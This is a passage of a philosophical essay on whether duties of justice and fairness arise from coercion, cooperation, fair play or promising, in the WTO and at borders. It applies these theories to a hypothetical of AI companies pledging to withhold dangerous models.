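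Those who think membership is voluntary can say that a state is not coerced into joining just because it would lose a lot by refusing. What Valentini calls the narrow definition of coercion requires one agent to intentionally force another to do something through a command backed by a threat of sanctions. WTO members do not command outsiders to join. They only decline to give outsiders the terms they give each other. A large loss from refusing also cannot be enough for coercion. Walton discusses the example of a person who is offered a billion pounds to tie someone's shoelaces. Refusing would cost her a fortune, but nobody has forced her to accept.

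The other side can agree about the shoelaces. If she refuses the money, she is no worse off than before, and her life may be acceptable. A patient who needs a medicine that only one pharmacist sells is in a different position. The pharmacist has not threatened her and may have had nothing to do with her illness, but her purchase is not voluntary in any sense that would show the price is fair. For a WTO member, it therefore matters how bad life outside would be, as well as how much better life is inside. A large economy might manage outside, but a small country that depends on exporting one crop might not.

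Both sides can be right, since a government that joins because staying out would do too much economic harm is neither coerced nor joining voluntarily. Nagel treats such cases as voluntary associations. Yet he holds states to a higher standard partly because people have no choice about belonging to them, and that reason applies as much to a small exporting country in the WTO as to a citizen. To keep classing the WTO as a voluntary association, Nagel has to rely on his other reasons, which are that states use force and claim to act in their people's name.

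Walton also faces a difficulty, because Olsaretti's test depends on why someone made a choice. If two governments had no good alternative to joining the WTO, the one that would have joined even with one did so voluntarily by her test, while the one that joined only because it lacked an alternative did not. The same rules would then be voluntary for one member and imposed on the other. If the point is to judge the WTO itself, it seems better to ask whether countries in that position have an acceptable way to stay out, whatever their governments want.

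Nagel can also say that the WTO binds governments and not individuals. Walton answers that the WTO binds the state and the state binds the citizen, so the WTO binds the citizen too. She can hardly escape by emigrating, because its rules apply almost everywhere. Even if that answer failed, he adds, states could still owe justice to one another, which is more than Nagel accepts. The link between the WTO and the citizen is stronger for some rules than for others. A government that must cut a tariff can usually choose how to replace the lost revenue, and its citizens can hold it responsible for that choice. But WTO rules require most members to grant patents lasting at least twenty years, and a patient who pays more for a medicine as a result can fairly attribute the higher price to the WTO.

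Walton also relied on the WTO's ability to enforce its rulings. He cited a finding that members had implemented 83 per cent of them, and he mentioned Antigua's victory over the United States in a dispute about online gambling. But the United States kept its restrictions, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending obligations worth $21 million a year.

Enforcement has since weakened. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. A government that loses a case can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing to the European Union over its ban on exporting nickel ore. Some members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals instead, but the agreement covers only those that choose to join. Powerful members can also disregard the rules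 more openly. In April 2025 the United States announced tariffs that differed from country to country, and remained a member.

A state can avoid an organisation's rule by leaving or by staying and ignoring the rule. A state would probably lose about as much by leaving the WTO now as when Walton wrote, but it risks less by ignoring the WTO's rulings. By Walton's own test, WTO rules are therefore easier to avoid than they were. They still bind weak countries more tightly than strong ones, because weak countries have more to fear from retaliation.

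It would be odd, though, if members had stopped owing one another justice when a few judges' terms ran out, and would start again once governments filled the vacancies. The philosopher Chris Bertram made a similar complaint about Nagel in a comment on *Nagel's Atlas* (Harry 2005), a blog post recommending Julius's paper. He found it silly that global justice should not apply at all until the first morning of a world state and then apply in full. On Bertram's summary, Julius holds that duties across borders grow gradually as people develop joint projects across them. Nagel considered and rejected a graded view of this kind, but how much members lose by leaving is itself a matter of degree. Anyone who thinks that this loss affects what members owe one another has a reason to expect the duties to come in degrees too.

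Whether company A joined voluntarily depends on what would have happened if it had not signed. A government had hinted at a harsher law, but that law might still have left A with an acceptable business if it bound all four companies equally. If so, A joined voluntarily, although it would have preferred neither the law nor the pledge. If officials had instead threatened to shut down A alone unless it signed, they would have coerced it even in the narrow sense.

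### Coercion without anyone in command

Valentini accepts that justice has to do with coercion but accuses Nagel and others of a "fetishism of state coercion". She argues that liberals object to coercion because it restricts freedom, and that threats are only one way of restricting it. A robber who demands the contents of a house at gunpoint restricts what the owner can do, but so does a thief who secretly empties the house.

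She therefore defines a broader kind of coercion between agents, which she calls interactional. A coerces B if A foreseeably and avoidably places non-trivial constraints on B's freedom, compared with the freedom B would have had if A had not intervened. A woman who locks her front door without knowing that her flatmate has forgotten her keys does not coerce the flatmate, because she could not have foreseen the result. Someone who eats the last biscuit does not coerce a colleague who wanted it, because the loss is trivial. But a chief executive who dismisses half the workforce does coerce them. Calling his action coercive means only that he owes the employees a justification, which he may have if, for example, the firm would otherwise go bankrupt.

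Systemic coercion works through rules that enough people support, without requiring anyone to give orders. In one of Valentini's examples of global interdependence, governments lower taxes on capital because investors would otherwise move their money elsewhere, not because another government ordered them to. They may then be unable to pay for justice at home. She argues that interactional coercion between states calls for principles to justify it, such as rules about when one state may interfere with another, and that global systemic coercion calls for principles of socioeconomic justice. On this view, a state is often the remedy for coercion that existed before it. She finds the same thought in Immanuel Kant, who held that people who cannot avoid one another ought to leave the state of nature and live under common laws.

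Valentini's definition of "coercion" can show that anyone who cares about coercion because it restricts freedom should care about these other restrictions too. This counts most directly against the philosopher Michael Blake, who bases his account of justice on individual autonomy. The definition cannot show that Nagel got his facts wrong about the WTO, because Valentini says she is not trying to capture how people ordinarily use the word. Nagel's reasons also differ from Blake's. Walton warns against reading Nagel as concerned simply with coercion, and Miklosi likewise separates him from theorists who appeal to autonomy. Nagel could agree that the market restricts a poor farmer's freedom and still deny that anyone does so in the farmer's name.

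The definition's breadth also causes problems. A baker who opens a better shop can foresee that the old bakery will lose its customers, and she could avoid this by not opening. If the loss is serious enough, she counts as having coerced her rival and must justify herself. Valentini could accept this and say that fair rules of competition justify what the baker does. But then almost any interaction with large effects raises a question of justice, and coercion does little to limit where justice applies. Measuring a person's loss against what that person was entitled to have would avoid this, but it would require knowing what justice demands before deciding whether it applies.

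If A and D both release models that they know could seriously restrict the residents' lives, both coerce the residents in Valentini's interactional sense. This is true whether or not they signed the pledge, and even though neither claims authority over the residents or intends to harm them. The companies may be under systemic pressure themselves, since each may be unable to hold back a model for long if the others keep releasing theirs, although no one has ordered it to compete. A complaint about that pressure would concern the rules of competition, and the company that happened to release a model last would not be the only one that had to answer it.

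### People turned away at the border

Border control involves force, so it is coercion in the ordinary sense of the word. Blake thinks that the state owes its citizens a concern for economic inequality because it coerces them and must justify that coercion to them. He denies that it owes foreigners the same concern. But Abizadeh points out that states constantly use force against foreigners, on a massive scale, to keep them out.

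Blake answers that border control is a different kind of coercion and needs a different justification. Abizadeh finds no difference that supports this conclusion. Borders matter no less to people's lives, since many people sell everything they own and risk death to cross one. It would again be perverse if a state owed foreigners less because it coerced them largely by executive decision, without the restraint of the system of law that citizens live under. Borders also affect the terms on which people work and trade, even if only domestic law governs property and contracts, because they help determine what jobs a migrant worker can take and what she can earn.

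Nagel's defenders make two replies that are hard to reconcile. Against the perversity objection, they say that, in practice, rulers who coerce people regularly claim that those people ought to obey. On immigration, they say that states do not ask foreigners to accept the coercion. Yet states make illegal entry an offence and punish people for it, much as tyrants punish disobedience. If such punishment is enough to show that a tyrant claims a right to obedience, it should be enough to show that a state claims one over the foreigners it excludes. The defenders' best response is probably to compare the foreigner to a passer-by outside a private house. The owner may say that the passer-by has a duty to stay out, without claiming any right to run his life. But this assumes that the state's title to its territory resembles an owner's title to a house, which is part of what the excluded foreigner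 disputes.

Even if states must justify their border control to foreigners, this may not require equality of wealth. A state could stop coercing a foreigner by letting her in, but it cannot stop coercing its own citizens without ceasing to govern. If every country opened its borders, the argument from border coercion would give no reason to redistribute wealth between them. While borders stay closed, the argument requires governments to justify the coercion, but we would need a further argument to show that this justification requires a global version of Rawls's difference principle.

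Like people at a border, the residents are greatly affected by a decision that others make without asking for their consent. But they cannot rely on Abizadeh's argument as it stands, because a company that releases a model does not send guards to keep anyone out. They would need something like Valentini's wider notion of coercion, or a complaint that does not depend on coercion.

Abizadeh points out that Blake's argument leaves room for such complaints. It shows at most that coercion is enough to trigger demands of justice. To exclude foreigners, Blake also needs the claim that nothing else is enough, and he has told Abizadeh in correspondence that no other trigger has been plausibly defended. A, B and C coerced nobody when they signed their pledge, so whether they owe one another fair shares of the burden depends on whether Blake is right that only coercion triggers such demands.

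## Can cooperation without coercion create duties of justice?

In "Global Justice, Reciprocity, and the State" (2007), Andrea Sangiovanni imagines that a terrorist attack has disabled the police and army of an otherwise ordinary country. For a while nobody can enforce the law, but most people keep obeying it and paying their taxes. Sangiovanni thinks it would be strange if they stopped owing one another socioeconomic justice during that time. If he is right, Blake is wrong to hold that only coercion can give rise to such duties.

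Freeman reaches a similar conclusion in *The Social and Institutional Bases of Distributive Justice*, using a more optimistic example. If everyone in a society accepted the same principles of justice and willingly followed them, the government would hardly need force, but people would still have to settle who could own what and how to divide what they produced. Freeman also thinks that appeals to coercion give the wrong kind of reason for economic equality, because they treat a fair share as compensation for having to obey. People ought to respect one another's property whether or not anyone forces them to, and nobody deserves compensation for doing what justice requires.

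These examples count for less against Nagel because the government in Sangiovanni's story, though it has lost its power to punish, still makes laws in its citizens' name and claims that they ought to obey. The government of Freeman's willing society presumably does the same. A better test would involve people who work together without anyone claiming to rule them, like the neighbours who clean up a park. They owe one another fairness as participants, but it is much less obvious that cooperation like theirs could create duties close to those of socioeconomic justice.

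The answer also depends on what counts as cooperation. Christian Barry and Laura Valentini, in *Egalitarian challenges to global egalitarianism*, consider the suggestion that people cooperate only if they interact on fair terms that they recognise as binding. On this definition, a small elite that designed the rules for its own benefit and imposed them on everyone else would owe nobody equality, although systems like that produce some of the worst inequalities. On a looser definition, people cooperate whenever they interact under stable rules that most of them know and follow. That includes almost any modern society, though not two strangers who trade now and then. It also includes the world economy, with its markets in capital and labour and its rules on trade and money. Anyone who thinks cooperation explains why citizens owe one another more than they owe foreigners therefore has to identify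 something that citizens in particular do together.

### What citizens do for one another

Sangiovanni argues that citizens jointly supply the goods a person needs to form a plan of life and act on it, such as security, courts and a stable system of property. *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism* (Heaney 2016) sets out this argument before criticising it. People contribute by paying taxes and obeying the law. A woman who grows rich from a chain of shops relies on millions of people who respect her property and keep their contracts. Many of them are poor, but she could not have done well without them. Sangiovanni holds that she owes them a fair return, and that among citizens a fair return has to aim at equality.

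The argument applies even to a nightwatchman state, which provides courts, police and an army but does not redistribute wealth. Its poorest citizens still obey the laws that protect other people's fortunes, so the rich do not make a fair return by supporting only that state. Sangiovanni also uses his theory to explain the demands of the disability rights movement. Disabled people comply with the law and pay taxes, but inaccessible buildings and inflexible working hours shut them out of much of the life they help to sustain. On his account, they can demand access as contributors, without having to appeal to pity.

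Sangiovanni does not extend duties of equality to the whole world, because he thinks international bodies supply too little. They have authority over few matters and could not keep a market or a legal system running without states. In his view, people who share more than this owe one another more, so members of the European Union, for instance, have some duties to redistribute wealth among themselves, though weaker ones than fellow citizens have.

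It is not clear why a fair return should mean equality. If two friends help someone move house and one carries twice as many boxes, that friend would normally be owed a larger favour. But on Heaney's reading of Sangiovanni, a citizen who contributes more to the state's institutions has no larger claim than one who contributes less. A defender could say that equal claims are a sensible starting point because nobody can work out how much of a shop owner's fortune depends on any one person's respect for the law. A libertarian can answer that the poor have already had their return, because the same courts and police protect them too.

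People who cannot contribute are a harder problem for the theory. Someone with a severe cognitive impairment may never pay tax or follow a law in any meaningful sense. She seems to have as strong a claim to equal treatment as any other citizen, but that is difficult to explain if equality is a return for what people contribute. Nagel can explain it more easily, since the state claims to act in her name too.

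Heaney accepts Sangiovanni's moral principle but argues that it applies across some borders, citing foreign ownership of capital and certain kinds of trade between states. For example, a pensioner in Oslo who lives partly on the profits of a Chilean mine depends on Chileans who respect the mine's property. If obeying the law is enough of a contribution inside a nightwatchman state, it is hard to see why it would not be enough when the owner lives abroad. Sangiovanni could reply that Chile, not a global institution, supplies the goods in this case. But the pensioner still benefits from what Chileans do, and may owe them something for it, perhaps through Chilean taxes. Heaney admits that the relations he identifies are fairly narrow. They might give particular foreigners a claim on the people who profit from their cooperation, but this falls well short of equality among all human beings.

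### Between humanitarian aid and equality

Nagel's critics can answer him without showing that people in different countries owe one another equality. Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* (Latin for "no justice outside the state?"), distinguish between weak and strong statism. Weak statists think that people owe one another equality only if they share a state, while strong statists think that people who do not share a state owe one another nothing beyond humanitarian duties. Nagel is a strong statist, but an argument that equality depends on the state supports only weak statism, which is compatible with owing people in other countries more than famine relief but less than an equal share.

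One such duty is inclusion. Roughly, a body whose rules have serious consequences for people must give their interests some weight in its decisions, though not necessarily equal weight. Cohen and Sabel discuss the International Labour Organization and the WTO as places where duties of this intermediate kind might apply. Suppose the WTO is considering a rule that would cut Bangladeshi garment workers' wages by a tenth without making any of them destitute. The workers may have no humanitarian complaint, but they could complain that the negotiators had failed to include them if nobody had asked how the rule would affect them.

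Although this norm is vague, outsiders can check some of what inclusion plausibly requires, such as whether the negotiators looked for evidence about the workers and gave reasons for their decision. Negotiators who gave the workers' interests a thousandth of the weight they gave their own exporters' interests could still claim to have counted them for something. But other duties of fairness are vague too. Mill thought justice could not settle what a co-operative workshop should pay its more skilled members, but it doesn't follow that the strongest members may take whatever they like.

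Inclusion may not rest on cooperation alone. Part of Cohen and Sabel's case against Nagel is that most countries cannot realistically leave the WTO. Freeman accepts that rules people cannot escape may raise claims of justice, even between countries, but thinks that socioeconomic justice requires more. If the lack of an exit is what matters, Cohen and Sabel's argument does not require the threat of force but still depends on another kind of involuntariness. It would then give little support for duties of justice among members of a club who can easily resign.

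It could do more for people outside the club. The residents cannot avoid the effects of what A, B and C agree. If the companies' panel decides how dangerous a model has to be before its owner must withhold it, the residents can reasonably demand that the panel consider their interests and explain its decisions to them. Their claim depends on the panel's influence over their lives, so they would have it even if the pledge never mentioned them.

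Chilton and Davis (2012), in *Equality, Procedural Justice, and the World Trade Organization*, look for justice in an institution's procedures. They reject what they call the exporting strategy, which takes a principle of equality designed for a single country and applies it to an international body. Some people value equality within a country because they think it unfair for anyone to be poor through bad luck, others because they worry that citizens cannot govern themselves as equals if a few are much richer than the rest. Neither concern necessarily has the same implications for a trade body made up of governments.

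Chilton and Davis propose instead that if an international institution creates a risk of wrongs such as coercion or deception, it should adopt procedures to protect people from them. Giving members a more equal place in those procedures can help. For example, WTO members formally decide by consensus, but a few dozen often try to work out a deal first in closed "green room" meetings. A small country that sees the terms late is easier to mislead or bully. Rules that gave every member enough time to study a draft would reduce that risk.

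On this account, a voluntary body can owe its members fair treatment even if the body itself does not coerce them. But coercion is still one of the dangers that make the procedures necessary, so the account is less useful where nobody threatens or lies. A poor country might attend every meeting, understand every draft and still accept bad terms because it needs access to the market. Deception is a serious risk among the AI companies, though, because B and C decide whether to hold back their models partly based on what A tells them about its own tests. By Chilton and Davis's reasoning, the pledge should give B and C a way to check A's claims.

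### Fair shares of the gains from trade

In *Fairness in Practice* (2012), Aaron James tries to find principles of fairness within the practice of trade. He argues that countries rely on one another's markets to raise their national incomes, and asks how they could reasonably expect one another to share the results. He compares what people have under trade with what they would have had without it. In his view, countries should protect people against the harms of trade and divide the gains equally, after adjusting for differences such as population, unless an unequal division favours poorer countries.

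If two countries of the same size have national incomes of 100 billion and 20 billion dollars, and trade between them adds 12 billion, James's principle gives each a claim to 6 billion. If the richer country takes 11 billion, the poorer one can complain, even though it is better off than before and nobody threatened it. But it cannot use this principle to complain about the gap of 80 billion that already existed. So James derives a comparative duty from cooperation, but it is a duty of fairness among participants, which is much narrower than socioeconomic justice. Brian Barry, with his example of the spice trade, would have asked why trade should create even this duty. James can reply that governments today not only permit exchanges but also jointly set and maintain the rules of the market they all depend on.

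A theory that starts from an existing practice may take unjust starting conditions for granted. If the richer country got its wealth by colonising the poorer one, splitting the new gains equally does nothing to repair the old wrong. James could say that the poorer country has a separate complaint about colonialism, but then fairness in trade is only part of what it can demand. The theory also struggles to account for what participants owe outsiders. Members of a price-fixing cartel could divide their profits fairly while cheating their customers. Similarly, a principle of fairness among companies A, B and C might settle how they should share the cost of holding back models without settling what they owe the residents.

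Risse (2012), in *A Précis of On Global Justice*, can accommodate these other complaints because he denies that justice depends on any single relation between people. He identifies five grounds of justice. A ground is a feature of a group of people that makes certain principles of justice hold among them, and each ground governs the distribution of different things:

| Ground of justice | What people can claim a share of |
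|---|---|
| Common humanity | Whatever their natural rights entitle them to |
| Membership in a state | Rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect |
| Humanity's collective ownership of the earth | The earth's resources and spaces |
| Membership in the global order | Whatever a further set of rights entitles them to |
| Subjection to the global trading system | The gains from trade |

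On this view, a foreign worker could have a claim to a fair share of the gains from trade without having a citizen's claim to a share of national wealth. Risse still thinks the state is special, because it enforces the law directly and people depend on it to secure their basic rights. He counts humanitarian duties as duties of justice because he thinks they are too stringent to be contrasted with it. His disagreement with Nagel on this point is largely about how to use the word "justice". He also disagrees with Nagel in substance, since he thinks an association such as the WTO can have distributive principles of its own.

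Risse admits that it is a significant loss to give up the idea that any two people either stand in the relation of justice or do not. If there can be many grounds of justice, a critic may suspect that Risse could add one whenever he wanted a new duty. In a later book, Risse and Gabriel Wollner argue that agents subject to the trade regime have a duty not to exploit one another. Suttle (2021), in *On Trade Justice, Power and Institutions*, raises a more specific difficulty by asking why being subject to the regime should create this duty in particular.

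According to Suttle, most plausible arguments that connect institutions to duties of justice take one of two forms. In a justificatory argument, an institution does something to people, such as coercing them, that is justified only if it also treats them in a certain way. In an enabling argument, an institution changes what people owe by making new things possible, for instance by assuring them that others will cooperate too. Suttle thinks that Risse and Wollner's argument about exploitation fits neither form well. They say that Nike acts unjustly by paying very different wages to different workers. But Nike could change its wages with or without a trade regime, so it is unclear why the regime should determine whether those wages are unjust.

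Endangering the residents would be wrong even without the AI companies' pledge, but the pledge could change what B owes them, in the way an enabling argument describes. If B would go bankrupt by being the only company to hold back a model, it may have some excuse for releasing a moderately risky one. Once A and C credibly agree to hold back theirs, B loses that excuse. The pledge can therefore give B a stricter duty to the residents even though B promised them nothing.

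### Fair play and the company that did not sign

In "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a more direct way for cooperation to create obligations. He argued that when people restrict their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right that others who have benefited follow the rules too. Hart distinguished this right from one that comes from a promise. The matching obligation is owed to the people who have done their part, so it is one of justice in the broad sense. Philosophers now call this the principle of fair play.

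Rawls adopted a stricter version in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He separated obligations, which people acquire through voluntary acts, from natural duties, such as the duty not to be cruel, which apply regardless of those acts. A person owes her share under the principle only if she has voluntarily accepted the benefits of a scheme or used the opportunities it offers. The scheme must also be just, so taking a share of the loot does not oblige a burglar to help the gang with its next robbery. Rawls thought that most citizens had not voluntarily accepted the benefits of their state, so he based their duty to comply with just institutions on a natural duty of justice.

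Robert Nozick attacked the principle with an example in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The neighbours on a street set up a public-address system and take turns running it for a day, playing records, telling stories and so on. One resident has sometimes opened his window and enjoyed listening. Nozick denies that this resident has to give up his day when his turn comes. He never agreed to the scheme, and he might prefer a free day to a year of broadcasts. Nozick thought people could otherwise impose debts on one another just by handing out benefits nobody had asked for. He compared this to throwing books into people's houses and then demanding payment.

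A. John Simmons replied in "The Principle of Fair Play" (1979) that Nozick's story counts against obligations from benefits that people merely receive, but not from benefits they accept. In one of his examples, Jones refuses to help his neighbours dig a well and tells them he wants nothing to do with it. Once they have finished, he sneaks out at night and takes the water. Jones never consented to the scheme, yet he has treated the others unfairly. People cannot avoid other benefits, such as cleaner air, without great inconvenience. Simmons says they accept these only if they take them willingly and knowingly, which includes understanding that the benefits come from a cooperative scheme and thinking them worth what they must contribute. Like Rawls, he doubted that many citizens accept the benefits of government in this way.

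George Klosko (1992) thought that Simmons had exempted too many people from duties of fair play. Some goods, such as defence against attack, are so important that we can presume everyone wants them. Klosko argued that people who receive such goods owe a contribution even if they did nothing to accept them, provided that the goods are worth the burdens of providing them and the scheme divides those burdens fairly. This makes fair play apply more widely, but it also brings back part of Nozick's worry, since the people who run a scheme may overestimate how much others need it.

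Under the principle of fair play, B and C have a simple complaint against A. A joined the scheme and gained from their restraint, so it owes its share even if the pledge was worded too loosely to amount to a promise. Company D is a harder case because it never joined. It competed for and won some of the customers B and C lost. It may also have gained from the goodwill that the pledge created for the whole industry, though it could not have avoided that benefit.

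Even so, D may not have accepted a benefit of the scheme. If one bakery closes on Sundays for religious reasons, a bakery across the road can serve its customers without acquiring a duty to close as well. The pledge was meant to reduce danger, not to supply D with business. But if D tells the government that no new law is needed because the industry already limits its own risks, D is deliberately using the others' restraint for its own purposes, much as Jones uses the well. B and C can then reasonably tell D to show restraint too or stop relying on theirs.

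Klosko's version might give D an obligation even without this lobbying, because its owners presumably also want to live in a world without dangerous models. But the same reasoning would apply to the residents, who might then owe the companies a share of the cost of holding back, perhaps through higher prices or taxes. Whether that is fair depends partly on whether the companies had any right to release the models. If they had no such right, the residents owe them nothing for holding back, just as pedestrians owe drivers nothing for not running them over.

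Whether the terms are fair matters for D too. If the others had rigged the risk threshold against D's model, D would have good reason to say that it owed the scheme nothing, though it would still owe care to the residents.

### Institutions that do not exist yet

Rawls's critics long argued about whether the world has a basic structure like that of a single society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Beitz thought in 1979 that global economic interdependence might already amount to a scheme of social cooperation, in which case Rawls's principles should apply to everyone. Others replied that even extensive trade does not make the world one society. Abizadeh argues that this reply is beside the point if cooperation is the basis of justice, because the demands of justice may be global even if no global basic structure exists.

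He distinguishes between the site of justice, meaning the kinds of things its principles regulate, and its scope, meaning the people who have claims on one another. Rawls's reason for focusing on institutions concerns the site. Many deals that are fair one by one can add up to an unfair result. A company might buy its rivals one at a time, each at a price the seller gladly accepts, until nobody else can enter the market. Rawls thought no practicable rules for individual buyers and sellers could prevent problems like this, so a society needs institutions that keep the background conditions fair.

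Abizadeh points out that Rawls's argument about background conditions makes institutions an instrumental condition of justice. They enable people who already interact to do so on fair terms, so people who lack them have a reason to create them if they can. A town without a court can still have unfair disputes, and their unfairness is a good reason to set up a court. The lack of a global basic structure would cancel the demands of justice only if such a structure were an existence condition, meaning that those demands could not arise without it. Rawls's argument does not show that they depend on it in this way.

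Freeman defends the opposite view. His term "distributive justice" roughly corresponds to socioeconomic justice. It covers how to design the institutions that make economic life possible, including property, contract and inheritance, and how to divide what people produce through them. People acquire claims by taking part in these institutions, following their rules and doing a fair share of the work. He accepts that some duties to relieve poverty may be global, and that other standards of economic justice apply to international institutions. But he thinks the world does not yet have the kind of institutions that call for distributive justice.

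This is a better defence than the one Abizadeh attacks, because Freeman does not treat institutions only as a means to fairness that people would owe one another without them. People who have not eaten together have no bill to split, and they have no duty to go to a restaurant to create one. But people in different countries already produce a great deal together, so Freeman has to show that this cooperation is too limited to create duties of distributive justice. His view also lets rich countries avoid claims of distributive justice by refusing to build shared institutions. That seems acceptable if they leave other countries alone, but less so if they keep trading with them and use their greater bargaining power to set the terms.

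Companies A, B, C and D have no common body that could test their models and divide the burden of holding them back. D might argue, following Freeman's reasoning, that it cannot owe a fair share until someone sets up a scheme that defines one. But if Abizadeh is right, and the companies already affect one another enough to owe one another fair terms, the lack of such a body is a reason for D to help create one. D could not use the same excuse with the residents, because they have a claim against it with or without a scheme.

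## When does a pledge bind, and who can demand that it be kept?

Under the principle of fair play, B and C can complain about A only if A benefited from their restraint. But if A made them a promise, they can complain whether or not it benefited. Someone who promises her neighbour a lift to the airport owes him the lift even if he has never done anything for her.

Philosophers have found this kind of duty puzzling. Most duties depend on something other than a wish to have them, such as injuring someone or borrowing money, but a promise seems to create a duty just because the speaker chooses to have one. Hume called this mysterious and compared it to transubstantiation, in which a priest's words supposedly turn bread into the body of Christ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) divides explanations into four main types, which appeal to a social convention, to the expectations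 that promises raise, to a power to bind oneself, or to a joint commitment. All four can explain why the driver owes her neighbour the lift, but they give different answers about a company that makes a pledge to nobody in particular.

### Conventions and expectations

On Hume's account, people can make promises only if there is a social practice of promising, just as they can score a goal in football only if there is a game of football. He thought people have limited generosity, so a farmer who helps a stranger with the harvest cannot rely on gratitude to get help in return. A practice of keeping promises makes such exchanges safer, and people who see its benefits come to disapprove of anyone who breaks a promise.

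Rawls combined the idea of a practice with fair play. Someone who breaks a promise free-rides on the practice of promising, because she has relied on trust that other people built by keeping their word. His principle of fidelity holds that people must keep the promises they make under a just practice of promising. If he is right, A acts wrongly for similar reasons when it breaks its word and when it fails to bear its share of the burden, although it free-rides on promising in the first case and on the safety scheme in the second.

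T. M. Scanlon objected that a free-rider wrongs everyone who supports the practice, whereas a promise-breaker mainly wrongs the person she made the promise to. If a builder promises to mend Ann's roof and never comes, Ann has a complaint that the rest of the town lacks. *Promises Practices and Reciprocity* (2014) defends the convention-based view against this objection. It argues that the rules of the practice give Ann a valid claim, and that the builder denies her the equal treatment they entitle her to by acting as if she had no claim. Murphy (2025) also defends Hume's position.

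Scanlon's own theory does not require a convention. He thinks that breaking a promise is wrong because people ought not to manipulate one another's expectations. Applied to two of the AI companies, his Principle F requires A to hold back a dangerous model if:

1. A voluntarily and intentionally led B to expect that it would;
2. A knew that B wanted to be assured of this;
3. A acted in order to give that assurance, and had good reason to believe that it had succeeded;
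4. B knew that A had these beliefs and intentions;
5. A intended B to know this, and knew that B did;
6. B knew that A had this knowledge and intention.

A may still release the model if B consents or A has a special justification. B does not need to show that it lost money.

Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace argue that this account is circular. B's obvious reason to expect A to hold back is that A has an obligation to keep its word. But according to Scanlon, A has no such obligation until B expects A to hold back. Kolodny and Wallace think a convention is needed to give B its initial reason to trust A.

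Another difficulty is whether people whom nobody trusts can bind themselves by promising. Scanlon discusses a friend who promises to repay a loan but has broken many such promises before. The lender expects nothing, so Principle F does not apply, and Scanlon suggests that the friend should repay out of gratitude. Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, finds this unconvincing, especially if the lender has made clear that the money is not a gift. She thinks the friend owes repayment simply because he promised. Otherwise people with a bad record could never make a binding promise, and so could never show that they had changed. If A had already broken three safety pledges, B and C might expect nothing from the fourth, but it would be perverse if A's bad record released it from that pledge.

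### Authority and joint commitment

Some philosophers think that a promise gives its recipient authority over part of what the promisor does. Hart described this in 1955 as a temporary authority over another person's will. If a driver promises a neighbour a lift, the neighbour can insist on it or release the driver. Joseph Raz thinks people have the power to give one another this authority because it is valuable in helping them cooperate and depend on one another. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, argues that people also want such authority for its own sake.

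Owens supports this by comparing promises with predictions. Suppose a woman tells the organiser of a coach trip to a demonstration that she hasn't decided whether to go, but almost certainly will, and that he can safely keep her a seat. She gives him as much reason to keep it as she would by promising to come. Yet if she reads the morning papers and decides not to go, she only has to warn him, whereas if she had promised, she would have to go unless he released her. This difference would be hard to explain if promises existed only to tell people what others will do.

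Shiffrin argues that people have the power to promise because they could not have close relationships on terms of equal respect without it. This reason does not obviously apply to companies, and Raz accepts that the value of such powers needs a somewhat different explanation when institutions hold them. One explanation is that B can hardly risk holding back a model unless A can commit itself to doing the same.

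Promises between companies have features that promises between friends lack. A firm that buys another company may want to take over that company's claim to have a promise kept, but nobody could buy a friend's claim to a lift. In *By Convention Alone*, Lewinsohn argues that theories that do not rely on conventions cannot explain how contractual rights are transferred or how bankruptcy cancels contractual debts. Conventions may have to settle some questions about companies' promises, such as who inherits them, but Lewinsohn's argument does not show that all promises depend on conventions.

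Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, starts with what people do together. For example, Bob asks Lily "Shall we dance?" and she answers "Yes! Let's". Each has openly expressed readiness to commit them both, so they are jointly committed to dancing. Normally, neither can cancel the commitment alone, and each has the standing to demand that the other conform and to rebuke the other for walking off. Gilbert contrasts this with a woman who regularly brings food to a homeless man. He may come to rely on her, and she may then have a moral reason to continue, but she has not committed her will to doing so.

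This account fits the pledge that A, B and C made together. Each openly expressed its readiness to hold back dangerous models along with the others, and all three knew that the others had. B and C can therefore rebuke A without having to prove that they trusted it.

### A pledge that nobody accepts

Suppose instead that A had published the pledge alone, as a commitment to the public, and nobody replied. What A would owe the residents depends on what a promise requires of its recipient:

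| Account | What the recipient must do or have | What A would owe the residents |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Whatever the practice of promising requires | Performance, if the practice treats published pledges as promises |
| Scanlon | An expectation that the promisor has knowingly raised | Performance, to those who wanted the assurance and received it |
| Owens | Acceptance, which silence can usually express | Performance, to those who knew of the pledge and did not refuse it |
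| Shiffrin | An easy opportunity to refuse the promise or waive it | Performance, perhaps to anyone who had that opportunity |
| Gilbert | A matching expression of readiness | Nothing based on joint commitment |

There is a good reason to give recipients some say. The philosopher Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which nobody can force on someone else. People may not want to be in another's debt, even for a favour. This matters less for the residents, who lose little if a company promises not to endanger them.

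A strict requirement of acceptance also excludes promises that seem binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hallie Liberto's work on recipients who are absent or not yet identified when the obligation begins. For example, a foundation that promises a scholarship to whoever comes top in next year's examination seems to have an obligation already, although nobody can yet accept. Small children cannot accept promises in the usual way either. One proposal is that a parent who makes a promise to her child can also accept it on the child's behalf, because she is already responsible for the child. By similar reasoning, an elected government might be able to accept A's pledge on the residents' behalf, though A could hardly do so itself.

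The pledge might also be closer to an oath than to a promise. Kyle Fruh argues in *Promising's Neglected Siblings* (2019) that oaths and vows also create obligations, but with a different structure from promises. In his view, someone who swears an oath does not owe its performance to anyone. If A's pledge were an oath, A ought to keep it, and anyone could criticise A for breaking it, but the residents could not complain that A had violated their right to performance. A's obligation would therefore not be an obligation of justice in the broad sense.

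### What counts as giving one's word

Owens holds that nobody can promise by accident, because a promisor must intend to take on an obligation and must communicate that intention. A speaker can therefore announce a firm decision and add "but I'm not promising". Even an insincere promise binds. A swindler who never intends to repay a loan still intends his victim to think he has taken on an obligation, and he deceives her by actually taking one on.

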